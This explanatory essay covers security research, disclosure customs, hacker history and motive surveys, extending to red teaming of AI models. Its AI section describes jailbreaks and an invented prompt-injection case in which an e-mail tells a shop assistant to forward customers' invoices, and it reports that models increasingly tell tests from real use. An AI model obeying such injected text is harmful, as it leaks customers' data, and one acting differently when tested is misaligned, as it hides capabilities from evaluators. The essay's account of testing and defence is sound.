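# Why security researchers probe systems, and how they disclose what they find, from software to AI models

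## What do security researchers do?

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems to learn about them, report them or publish them. Some are paid a salary, while others work unpaid in their spare time, testing products that nobody asked them to test. The field took shape in the 1990s, when hackers, academics and system administrators began trading details of software flaws on public mailing lists. It spread quickly to AI models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have their own vocabulary and customs about who hears of a flaw first, and they have argued about those customs from the start.

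### One flaw in a web shop

An invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Ana buys a lamp from a web shop and opens her invoice in a browser. The web address ends in 1041. Out of curiosity, she changes the number to 1042, and a stranger's invoice appears, showing their name, home address and purchases.

The shop's server had checked that Ana had logged in, but not that invoice 1042 was hers to see. That missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can use to make a system break its own security rules. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, counts breaches of an "explicit or implicit" security policy, so the shop need not have written down that customers may not read each other's invoices. Definitions vary. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, lists eighteen for *vulnerability*, including "the inability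 to withstand adversity".

An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to reach a chosen result. Ana's exploit is a web address with one digit changed. Researchers often attach a harmless exploit, called a proof of concept, to a report to show that the flaw is real.

The vendor is the company or maintainer responsible for the product and able to fix it. If the shop wrote its own software, it is the vendor. If it licensed the software from another firm, that firm is the vendor, and other shops running the same code probably leak invoices too. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a guide to handling reports, uses a separate term, "deployer", for whoever must install the fix.

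That fix, called a patch, would here be a few lines of code that check, on every request, whether the invoice belongs to the person asking. A website's operator can fix the flaw for everyone by changing the code once on its own server, and often does so without any public notice. Software on customers' own machines takes longer to fix because each copy stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

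Severity is a judgment of how much harm a vulnerability could do, and vendors use it to decide what to fix first. Ana can only read invoices. The severity would be higher if she could also change the delivery addresses, but it is already fairly high because the invoice numbers run in sequence and a short program could collect all of them. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch, so called because the vendor has had zero days to work on one. People also use the word for the exploit, or for an attack that uses it. CERT/CC avoids the word, and a 2015 post on its blog described it as very hard to define.

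Ana's flaw, called an insecure direct object reference, takes little skill to exploit but can do great damage. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning by American and Australian security agencies, links it to the 2019 exposure of more than 800 million financial files, including bank statements, and to a 2021 leak of text messages, call records and locations from hundreds of thousands of phones. Programmers cannot fix it with a ready-made component, because every application has its own rules about who may see what. Broken access control, the broader category that includes it, came first in the nonprofit OWASP's November 2025 ranking of web risks, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*.

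### Who does the probing

Ana found her flaw by accident, but other people would look for it deliberately. They might well type the same address, but under quite different arrangements.

An employee of the shop can read the code before release and ask a colleague to add the check. A penetration tester is an outsider the shop hires for a limited job, usually with a contract that lists the systems in scope. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers use the same tools and techniques as attackers and mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any single one. For example, an invoice that reveals an administrator's e-mail address matters more if the password-reset page is also weak.

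A red team imitates an attacker and tests the whole organization. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organization's missions or business processes. The shop's red team might skip the website and phone the help desk, or walk into the warehouse in a borrowed uniform. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) includes physical entry and deceptive e-mails among the standard methods. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice and respond.

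Bounty hunters have no such contract. They respond to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, and earn money only when they find something. Academics usually want to answer a more general question, such as how many of a thousand shops share the flaw, and plan to publish the answer even if the shops object. Hobbyists probe systems out of curiosity, without being invited or asking permission. Ana is one this evening. The same person can be a penetration tester by day and a hobbyist at night.

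### White, gray and black hats

Hackers classify themselves and each other as white, gray or black hats, terms borrowed from Westerns in which the hero wore white. In *Wearing Many Hats*, a history of how hackers became professionals in the 1990s, Goerzen and Coleman use the colors to describe how willing hackers are to work inside or outside the law. Falk (2004), in *Gray Hat Hacking*, defines the terms more concretely. A white hat is typically a professional hired by a company to secure its systems. A black hat breaks into other people's systems without permission and alters data. A gray hat also breaks in without permission, but does so to make the system safer.

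Technique cannot do this sorting. The shop's server log would show the same request for invoice 1042 whether it came from Ana, a penetration tester or a thief. It helps more to ask whether the owner agreed and what the person was after. Agreement plus a protective purpose makes a white hat, and the absence of both makes a black one. Gray covers the people who meant well and did not ask. (An employee who has every right to open the invoices, and sells them, gets no hat. Security staff call that an insider threat.)

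After a news article listed the computer scientist Edward Felten as a gray hat, he replied in *What Color Is My Hat?*, on the blog Freedom to Tinker, that the category does not exist. He argued that anyone who breaks into a system without the owner's permission, or infringes a copyright, is a black hat, and everyone else is a white hat. He complained that journalists used "gray" for whoever had annoyed a vendor. Vendors were easy to annoy. ZDNet's *When is hacking a crime?* (2002) describes a small security firm that reported nearly 20 holes in an operating system to Hewlett-Packard, which threatened to sue the firm the same summer. Felten's rule is simple, but it depends on what counts as breaking in. Ana typed an address into a browser and the server sent her the page, and she and the shop's lawyers would disagree about whether that was breaking in.

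Falk keeps the gray category and condemns it on utilitarian, Kantian and Aristotelian grounds. Some of the arguments are weak. One is that an intruder who repairs a system keeps its administrators from doing the duty they are paid to do, which would count equally against a passer-by who puts out a fire before the fire brigade arrives. Falk's practical argument is much stronger. An administrator who finds traces of a break-in cannot tell a gray hat from a black hat posing as one, and has to hunt for hidden back doors either way. Consent can be documented, so it is easier to check than an intruder's purpose. But Falk's gray hat enters a running system and changes it. Ana did far less than that, and someone who buys a router and takes it apart at home has not entered anyone else's system.

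The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, also describes a dilemma in its advice to well-meaning researchers who access systems without permission. If Ana tells the shop, she admits to something that may be an offense under computer crime law, but if she keeps quiet, the next person who edits the number can see the invoices too. Some vendors now offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Many researchers practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date.

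### AI models as targets

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Its developer then trains it to answer some questions and refuse others. The text given to the model is called the prompt. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep the model from producing certain content, such as training it to refuse or using a separate filter to screen prompts and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

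Suppose Ana's shop adds an assistant built on such a model. A customer who persuades it to give instructions for something illegal has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the assistant reads. For example, if the assistant also sorts the shop's e-mail, someone could send a message telling it to forward other customers' invoices. The model receives its instructions and the e-mail as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may comply and leak the same invoices that Ana saw. The person using the assistant is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

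The chipmaker NVIDIA, which tests its own models before release, divides the work roughly this way in *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (LLM stands for large language model). Its security testers handle prompt injection that violates a security property such as confidentiality. Its content testers handle jailbreaks and other unwanted output, and need help from ethicists or lawyers to judge what they find. Some behavioral flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, can occur without an attacker, so the word "vulnerability" fits them even less well.

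Attacking a chatbot takes no programming. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were doing it in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Their job titles included research scientist, penetration tester, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". The researchers considered this the first time that people could hack computers in ordinary language and that anyone who could read could judge the results.

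How researchers can test a model and how its developer can respond largely depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log what they type, ban them, or change the model for everyone overnight. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone may download them. Researchers can then test a copy on their own computers, without an account that someone might close. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train it to stop refusing requests. In both kinds of model, the tendency to refuse is spread across a vast number of weights, so an engineer cannot fix a failure by finding the one faulty weight or adding a missing line of code.

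Testing AI models has also become less certain. Ana's web shop didn't work any better during testing, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

This testing is usually called red teaming, a term that comes from the military. Majumdar and colleagues trace the color to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The phrase seems to be American. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates its formal use by the US military to as early as the 1960s, when a red team modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union and a blue team stood for the United States. Members of a red team belonged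 to the side they were testing, and their job was to play the opponent well enough to show where a plan would fail.

The idea spread to computing in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems. In the 1990s, companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI, mainly for AI-assisted hacking and for inputs that fool machine-learning systems. It also asked whether such exercises could find most of the serious vulnerabilities, or whether there were too many possible points of attack.

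Most people who began red teaming AI models in late 2022 did not call it that. When Inie and colleagues asked interviewees what they called the work, six said prompt engineering and four said red teaming, while others offered scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. One participant said prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want that its creators did not. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" and defined it as a limit-seeking, manual and non-malicious activity that depends on shared effort and an "alchemist mindset". The "non-malicious" part deserves some caution because they had recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to an interviewer.

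Red teaming is no longer always manual. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a common automated setup in which one model attacks, the target responds, and a third model judges whether the response counts as a failure. Older models tend to make better attackers because their own safeguards are weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that such automated methods are not clearly distinct from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of tests. The distinction matters when interpreting results. NVIDIA points out that a single failure proves a failure is possible, but a perfect score on a public benchmark proves little, since a developer can patch a model against those prompts.

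"Red teaming" now covers almost any attempt to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to learn its weaknesses, including getting it to tell offensive jokes. But it often examines less than a military red team did, which questioned the whole plan. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams mostly test a finished model and ignore the people and systems around it, as well as whether anyone should have built it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed. That tells a buyer very little, because the term can mean so many things.

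AI companies also use "red team" in its older sense, for a team that may try to steal a model's weights rather than test the chatbot's answers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that companies can generally buy tests of this kind that imitate ordinary criminals and some capable state hackers, but that there is no standard specification for imitating the most advanced attackers.

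## What did hacker culture teach about curiosity and secrecy?

Hackers of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s believed that a curious person should be free to take any system apart, whoever owned it, and that people who learn how a system works should share what they know. Security researchers inherited both beliefs, but the belief in sharing has lasted better. The belief in taking apart other people's systems lost much of its appeal after a student's program jammed thousands of computers in 1988.

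### The hacker ethic

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a hack was originally an ingenious prank or feat of engineering, ideally with no practical use. From about 1958, members of the student model railroad club spent their nights using the TX-0, a computer that had outlived its military purpose. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *When Hackers Were Heroes* (Communications of the ACM) that this was unusual, because most people handed their programs to an operator and never touched the machine.

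A generation later, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) summarized the students' values as a "hacker ethic" of six principles in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution*. The students issued no manifesto, and Levy says they silently agreed on the principles.

The first principle is that access to computers, and to anything that might teach you how the world works, should be "unlimited and total". Levy (2010), in a later edition of *Hackers*, describes how hackers applied this to locked rooms by copying master keys, crawling above false ceilings to get into offices, and taking correspondence courses in locksmithing so that they could legally buy restricted key blanks. They argued that a million-dollar computer could stand idle all night because the 75-cent part that would fix it was in a locked cabinet. They usually returned the tools they borrowed, but they also took relays and diodes for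 the model railroad and did not think of it as stealing, which Levy calls "a willful blindness".

The second principle is that all information should be free. The hackers kept their programs in an open drawer, where anyone could take one and improve it, so nobody had to write the same thing twice. The person who wrote a program therefore didn't really own it. Passwords offended the hackers even more than locks. When MIT set up a shared computer with accounts and passwords, the hackers found a way around the passwords, and sometimes printed out the whole list and left it under an administrator's door.

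The third principle is to mistrust authority and promote decentralization. Hackers didn't respect a rule just because someone in charge had made it. The fourth is that hackers should judge each other by their hacking and ignore "bogus criteria such as degrees, age, race, or position". They accepted Peter Deutsch, a twelve-year-old, on this basis. By the same standard, a graduate student who wrote poor code had a weaker claim to the machine, even with an official project, because the hackers considered the work a waste of computer time.

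The last two principles are that you can create art and beauty on a computer, and that computers can change your life for the better. They help explain why the hackers took locks and ownership so personally, though neither principle mentions them. The hackers thought they were being kept from something wonderful that could be shared without anyone losing anything.

The hackers' curiosity sometimes caused problems for other people. One night in the 1960s, a student named Stewart Nelson and a few others opened up a newer computer, the PDP-1, and rewired it to add an instruction. They tested it with their own software, and it worked. The next day Margaret Hamilton, a programmer who later ran the work on the Apollo spacecraft's onboard computers, found that her weather simulation had stopped working. She used the manufacturer's software, which the hackers despised and had not thought to test.

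The laboratory's administrator, Russell Noftsker, found that better locks only made breaking in more interesting to the hackers. He settled for an unspoken agreement that they could climb into his office as long as they never told anyone. The secrecy was odd for people who wanted all information to be free, but it let everyone else go on believing their offices were private.

### Telephones

The hackers admired the telephone network more than any other system, and they toured its exchanges out of curiosity. In the winter of 1960–61 they mapped MIT's internal lines by dialing one code after another and asking whoever answered where they were. Some lines led to defense contractors across the country. Levy reports that the hackers thought it bad form to profit from such connections. Nelson, who programmed the PDP-1 to imitate the phone company's signals, disapproved of students who built devices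 just to get free calls. When he and his friends found a faulty line, they reported it for repair.

This was an early form of the unrequested, unpaid testing that security researchers do now. It had the same weakness because the hackers decided for themselves what counted as harm. They also made free calls around the world, sometimes by posing as phone company staff. One hacker, Alan Kotok, said that if a design flaw let calls through, "that was their problem, not mine."

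By the early 1970s, telephone explorers, or phone phreaks, had formed a community. Ron Rosenbaum introduced them to the public in *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, a 1971 article in Esquire. Some were blind teenagers who had learned the network by ear. The best known, John Draper, told Rosenbaum that he explored the phone network to learn about a system, and that a computer was a system too. Many others just wanted free calls, and the phone company could not tell from its records which motive a caller had.

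In January 1986, shortly after his arrest, a young hacker named Loyd Blankenship wrote *The Conscience of a Hacker* (1986) under the name The Mentor. It appeared in Phrack, an electronic magazine for hackers, and people still quote it. Schneier on Security's *1980s Hacker Manifesto* (2026) marked its fortieth anniversary. Blankenship describes a bright, bored pupil who feels talked down to until he discovers computers. "My crime is that of curiosity," he writes. He does not say why he was arrested, so readers cannot judge whether curiosity was his only offense.

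He also defends using a phone service "without paying for what could be dirt-cheap", arguing that profiteers run it. This argument doesn't depend on curiosity. If the price is unjust, anyone may refuse to pay it, and someone who only wants to explore could still pay the bill. The MIT hackers had at least tried to keep the two arguments separate.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, began spreading across the internet. The internet then linked about 60,000 machines. The worm's author was Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University and the son of the chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), the worm got in through flaws in standard software and by guessing common passwords. It deleted nothing, but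 it made so many copies of itself that machines became extremely slow or crashed.

Morris had tried to prevent that. Each copy was supposed to check whether the machine already had one, and if it did, one of the two would quit. But an administrator could have stopped the worm by making a machine falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris had about one copy in seven keep running regardless. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. A computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections in one night. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 copies running.

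Poor communication also hampered attempts to stop the worm. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 in the morning with brief instructions for stopping it. The message took more than a day to get through the overloaded network. People at Berkeley and MIT learned that the first patch was not enough but never publicized the finding, and administrators at Purdue found out twelve hours later, when their patched machines caught the worm again.

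Spafford estimated that the worm infected fewer than 5% of machines on the network, for no more than a few days. He avoided guessing at the motive. The worm had no code to destroy data, but it was designed to hide and had no code to stop it from spreading. Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year. In January 1990 a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer crime law, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991. It accepted that he had wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security, but held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, not that he meant to cause damage. Morris later became a professor at MIT.

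### Does curiosity give you the right to enter?

Spafford conceded that some senior computer professionals had probably started their careers by breaking into machines at their colleges. He called this "clearly inappropriate now", whether or not it had been acceptable at the time, because businesses, careers and possibly lives had come to depend on computers. The worm is evidence for his view, because Morris was a capable programmer who thought about the main risk in advance and still got it wrong. Nelson had made much the same mistake with the PDP-1, but that broke only one weather program.

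Hackers replied that they were there to learn, that they took nothing, and that the owners should have secured their machines. After the worm, some people proposed rewarding Morris and punishing the vendors and operators. Spafford compared this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. His comparison seems right for the operators, many of whom had neither the source code nor the expertise to fix anything, but it is less convincing for the vendors, who had sold the vulnerable software.

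The computer scientist Dorothy Denning was more sympathetic to the hackers in a 1990 paper that Phrack carried. She had talked with nine of them, aged 17 to 28, and found that they shared many concerns with other computer professionals. She described them as learners and explorers who wanted to help. But her sample was small and included only hackers who agreed to talk to an academic. Good intentions also don't answer Spafford's argument, since Morris may have had them too.

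Spafford also opposed secrecy. He warned that restricting technical information would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to fight the next attack. People in many places had beaten the worm by taking it apart and mailing each other the results. He rejected the hackers' claim to unlimited access but accepted much of their case for free information.

Hackers were also losing their best argument for access to other people's computers. In 1960, a student who wanted to understand computers had to use someone else's. By the early 1980s, as Haigh notes, millions of Americans could program at home. A curious person could now buy a product and attack their own copy without breaking into anyone's system.

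### How hackers became professionals

Within weeks of the worm, the Pentagon's research agency set up the emergency response team that became CERT/CC. The team issued warnings about flaws, but hackers and many administrators found them too vague to use. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the details. This policy, full disclosure, caused a long dispute over who should hear of a flaw first. It also greatly improved the hackers' reputation. *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's history, describes Bugtraq as a "trading zone" where hackers discussed their work with academics, administrators and vendors' staff, whose addresses included NASA's. People who posted good work there became known for it. Some dropped their handles and used their real names, partly so that employers could find them.

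L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, did this more effectively than anyone. They published flaws, often in Microsoft's products, along with tools that demonstrated them. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a program that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw" and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. That summer L0pht sent the mailing lists a new version of its own password-cracking tool, L0phtCrack, with technical details and many insults.

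The argument also took place in person. DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, had started in 1993, and its founder added Black Hat, a more corporate conference, in 1997. Between the two events that year, Microsoft employees had dinner with three of their loudest critics. One of them, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, known as Mudge, said he nearly walked out after seven minutes because "they were so not getting it". In May 1998 he and six other L0pht members testified before a Senate committee, under their handles, and told the senators they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. The government was now asking hackers for advice, eight years after it had put Morris on trial for something similar.

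Companies later began paying hackers for their skills. L0pht became part of a security company, @stake, around 2000. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring hackers, a policy one L0pht member summed up as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Among those hired was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake.

Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers with much of this change. They argue that hackers made themselves employable by publishing flaws openly and by working on their public image, with help from journalists. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was present for much of it, thinks they captured the history well. But they relied on dozens of interviews as well as archives, and people who succeeded tend to remember their own efforts. The dot-com boom, fear of the Y2K bug and the attacks of September 11, 2001 also brought a great deal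 of money into security. Companies would have had to hire somebody anyway, and the hackers' publications probably explain why they hired hackers.

In a 2002 exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, one writer complained that hackers had become "profiteers" who wanted money and glory, and another imagined members of the hacker group L0pht lighting cigars with hundred-dollar bills.

### Testing the romantic picture

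Levy called his hackers heroes, and Coleman (2012) notes in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls* that academics, journalists and hackers themselves commonly define hackers by his list of principles. She thinks a single ethic is too simple, because phone phreaks, underground hackers and internet trolls have their own traditions, in which breaking rules and putting on a show matter a great deal. *A Sociology of Hackers* (1998), by the sociologists Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor, describes a loose, largely anonymous and overwhelmingly male community. Secrecy was awkward for its members because they had to hide break-ins from the police but tell other hackers about them to gain recognition and share what they had learned.

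The MIT hackers' independence depended on the Department of Defense, which paid for everything their laboratory did, including the pranks. When demonstrators protested outside in the late 1960s against computing's role in the Vietnam War, the hackers could not see what it had to do with them. Haigh observes that by then the hackers, who had considered locked doors an outrage, were protected by steel barricades and electronic locks.

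They were also less open than the fourth principle suggests. They sorted people into "winners" and "losers" by programming skill, and Levy reports that one of them, Brian Harvey, disliked seeing colleagues treated as outcasts for not being brilliant. The list of bogus criteria omits sex in both the 1984 text and the 2010 edition, although Haigh quotes a version that includes it. Levy calls the group "an exclusively male culture" and writes that it never had a star female hacker. Bill Gosper, one of the leading hackers, attributed this to genetics. But the share of computer science students who were women rose until 1985 and then fell sharply, far too fast for genes to explain. Haigh suspects that the image of the bedroom hacker contributed to the fall, though he admits that the timing alone cannot prove it.

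In the 2000s, security jobs and conferences drew some of the people whom the earlier scene had put off. Goerzen and Coleman give the examples of Snyder and Katie Moussouris, who were never quite comfortable in the 1990s underground and later brought hackers' methods into companies and government.

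## Why do people probe systems?

Hackers have long said that curiosity drives them, and researchers have tried to check this with questionnaires and interviews. The answer depends a lot on whom they ask. People who break into servers or chatbots unpaid mostly name curiosity and fun, while bug bounty hunters rank money first, only slightly ahead of learning. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and people have reasons to prefer some answers to others.

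Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when someone does something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic when they do it to get something else, such as pay, reputation or a job. Ana had an intrinsic motive when she changed a digit in a web address to see what would happen. If she had done the same thing to collect a bounty, her motive would have been extrinsic.

Some common motives don't fit into either group. People can learn for pleasure or to earn more later. Worry about harm is even harder to classify. Inie and colleagues count it as intrinsic in their study of people who attack chatbots. But someone who tests a chatbot to prevent an accident would presumably be just as happy if somebody else prevented it, while someone who tests it for fun wants to do the testing themselves.

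### Curiosity and break-ins

*Hackers' Motivations* (Madarie, 2017) compares five earlier attempts to measure why people hack. Their results differ, largely because they studied such different people. At the Black Hat conference in 2014, the security firm Thycotic asked 127 self-described hackers for their main motive. Fun or thrills was the most common answer, at 51%, and only 18% chose money. German federal police questioned 599 people who had used stolen details of other customers' internet accounts, and 51% gave economic reasons. Only six admitted to breaking into a customer's computer, so the survey mostly covered people who wanted free internet access.

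One of the five studies categorized the text of 462 web pages that hackers had defaced, without questioning anyone. Of these pages, 71% contained pranks or boasts, most often a jeer at the site's administrator. This method doesn't rely on what people tell an interviewer, but people who deface web pages are also performing for an audience.

Madarie's survey covers 65 men, most of them in the Netherlands, recruited through a university, security conferences, online forums and Madarie's personal contacts. All of them knew about computer security, but ten had never tried to get past an organization's defenses without permission. Each man rated five motives for doing so from 1 to 5. Intellectual challenge and curiosity, treated as a single motive, averaged 4.44, far above recognition from peers (1.69), justice (1.56), teamwork (1.51) and money (1.24).

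Madarie compared these ratings with how often the men broke in. Curiosity had no detectable relationship with frequency (a correlation of −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Men who cared more about recognition made more attempts (0.28), and men who cared more about teamwork got in more often (0.27). Madarie suspects that hackers name curiosity partly because they learned to from hacker culture. Curiosity is a respectable motive, and hackers who can't quite say why they hack may give the reason they have heard most often.

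That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. At least half of the men gave curiosity the highest possible score, so the score could hardly separate the frequent intruders from the occasional ones. A motive that most hackers share may not predict who hacks most often. The links with recognition and teamwork are also weak, and they come from a table of nearly a hundred correlations, a few of which would look significant by luck alone. Even if the links are real, frequent hacking may be the cause, because people who break in often probably meet other hackers and then start to care what those hackers think.

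The survey also asked about general values, and men who cared less about conformity broke in more often. Madarie concludes that hackers may act more on what they dislike than on what they value, which would suit the old hacker principle of mistrusting authority. A simpler explanation is that breaking into a company's server is illegal, and people who care about rules tend not to do it, however curious they are.

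The low score for money is weak evidence about why people do security research in general. The questions were about entering systems without the owner's consent, which no owner pays for, and anyone who sold what they found would have had good reason not to mention it.

### What bug hunters want

Money matters far more where someone is offering it. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, ran three studies of people who look for vulnerabilities in return for bounties. In 2019 they asked 56 hunters to list everything that mattered to them, and merged the answers into 54 factors. Then 159 hunters, including a few from the first group, rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters about the reasons for their answers.

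Ten of the 54 factors are benefits of bug hunting:

| Benefit | Hunters who listed it unprompted (of 56) | Estimated worth |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 20 | 0.140 |
| Legal safe harbor | 4 | 0.118 |
| Flexible hours and location | 16 | 0.095 |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 4 | 0.013 |

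The worth figures come from a Bradley-Terry model, which ranks items by comparing them in pairs and uses only which of two factors a person rated higher. Averaging the ratings would have been simpler, but it assumes that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is as big as the step from "very" to "extremely", and nobody knows whether it is. Ignoring ties, the chance that a hunter rates one benefit above another is the first one's worth divided by the sum of the two. For money against learning, this is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.170), or about 53%. For money against reputation, it is about 80%.

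Money comes first overall, but many bug hunters would rank learning or enjoyment above it. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more than money. One looked for programs that paid nothing, because bugs were easier to find there.

Reputation ranked ninth out of ten, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had made it look important. I would not dismiss it, because the two surveys gave different results. Nearly three times as many hunters mentioned reputation as altruism when they wrote their own lists, but altruism ranked higher when they rated a list someone else had written. People may not think of altruism until they see it on a form, and they may also dislike ticking a box that says they want to be admired.

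Learning is only partly an intrinsic motive. Half of the interviewees described it as an unavoidable part of the work, whether it happened naturally as they worked or they had to learn new techniques to stay relevant. One taught himself GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a server, because he wanted to find a bug in a system that used it. Three complained about the constant pressure to keep up.

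The samples have gaps that the researchers mostly acknowledge. They recruited many of the 159 respondents by writing to people with public bug reports, so the survey largely misses anyone who tried bug hunting, earned nothing and gave up. Those people may have had different motives, or the same motives and less luck. Most of the hunters who disclosed their income made less than $30,000 a year from bounties, and some presumably relied on income from another job.

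There is also some evidence from behavior. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that hunters reported more high-value bugs after Google tripled its rewards. Other large programs did not raise their rewards then, so some of those hunters may have moved from another company's products. Money influences where people look for bugs, but it is harder to tell how many would stop looking without it.

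### Surveys by the companies that sell hackers' services

The largest surveys come from bounty platforms, companies that connect hackers with paying customers. Akgul and colleagues regard the platforms' reports as marketing and note that nobody has independently verified them. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) has over 2,000 responses from hackers on the company's own platform. Asked which words best described why they hack, 74% of respondents chose financial gain, 52% opportunities, 51% new experiences, 36% the greater good, 29% recognition and 26% the thrill.

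The published list contains neither curiosity nor learning, and "new experiences" is a poor substitute for wanting to know how something works. Respondents can't choose a motive that isn't on the form. *The 2021 Hacker Report*, from the rival platform HackerOne, did include learning, and 85% chose it, compared with 76% for money and 65% for fun.

How the question is asked matters just as much. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2023*, a survey of 1,000 hackers, 75% named something other than money as their main motive. In 2026, almost the same share chose money, but hackers' motives need not have changed. The 2023 figure covers only main motives, while the 2026 percentages add up to about 344%, so respondents must have chosen more than three motives each on average. Someone who hacks mainly to learn but also likes being paid would have counted as non-financial in 2023 and financial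 in 2026.

Most of the 2026 respondents agreed that hacking is becoming more about money than curiosity or fun. But that is their opinion of hackers in general, and people often think their field was purer before newcomers joined. In the same survey, 61% said they had done something purely for laughs while hacking.

Bugcrowd also reports that 85% of respondents consider reporting a critical vulnerability more important than making money from it, and that 98% are proud of their work. Few people would probably say no to either, and both answers would reassure a nervous customer. The figure for money also helps the company, because it supports the advice that customers should offer competitive rewards. The numbers may be accurate, but they only describe people who use Bugcrowd and answered the questions the company selected.

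### Breaking chatbots for fun

In the two months after ChatGPT came out, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked chatbots. These interviews are unusually valuable because hardly anyone could earn a living that way yet, and there were few established reasons to give for doing it. The researchers talked to each person by video for about an hour on average and asked for a live demonstration. Three of them then labeled the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, a method called grounded theory, which is good for finding out which motives exist but not for counting them. In their write-up, "most" means more than 14 participants and "many" means 7 to 13.

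The five traits in their definition of red teaming (limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual, shared and alchemical) came out of these conversations. Asking for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries, as one participant had, doesn't count because it tests no limits. The effort was shared in that even strangers copied and adapted each other's prompts. They were careful about credit, and one man stressed that his blog post was mostly a collection of other people's examples. The work was alchemical because people mixed things together without knowing why they worked. One participant compared the activity to hacking at something with a machete.

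This definition of red teaming excludes attacks that people keep secret. Someone who quietly jailbreaks a model to write scam e-mails might have every trait except the lack of malice, but would not appear in the study.

Most participants said they did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Another tried to get the model to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the comic-book character Drax. When that failed, he asked for a story in which the two discussed their feelings, and he liked it better than his original idea. Some people played games with a set goal, such as getting the model to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead.

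Curiosity often started with a small question about whether the model would do a particular thing. One man described falling into a "trance state of trial and error" and losing an hour or two to something he had not planned to try. He also gave a reason he called banal: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." His motives were both intrinsic and extrinsic. Curiosity may well explain the unplanned hour or two, and the hope of a job may explain why he kept at it in the following weeks.

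Many participants also worried about what the technology might do, though they disagreed about which dangers mattered. They most often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking, and the ease of hijacking any product that takes instructions in ordinary language. One participant wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could make these models break down, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have them under control. The same person didn't much care whether a model says racist things. Another thought that stopping offensive output was commercially important but doubted that it mattered much in theory.

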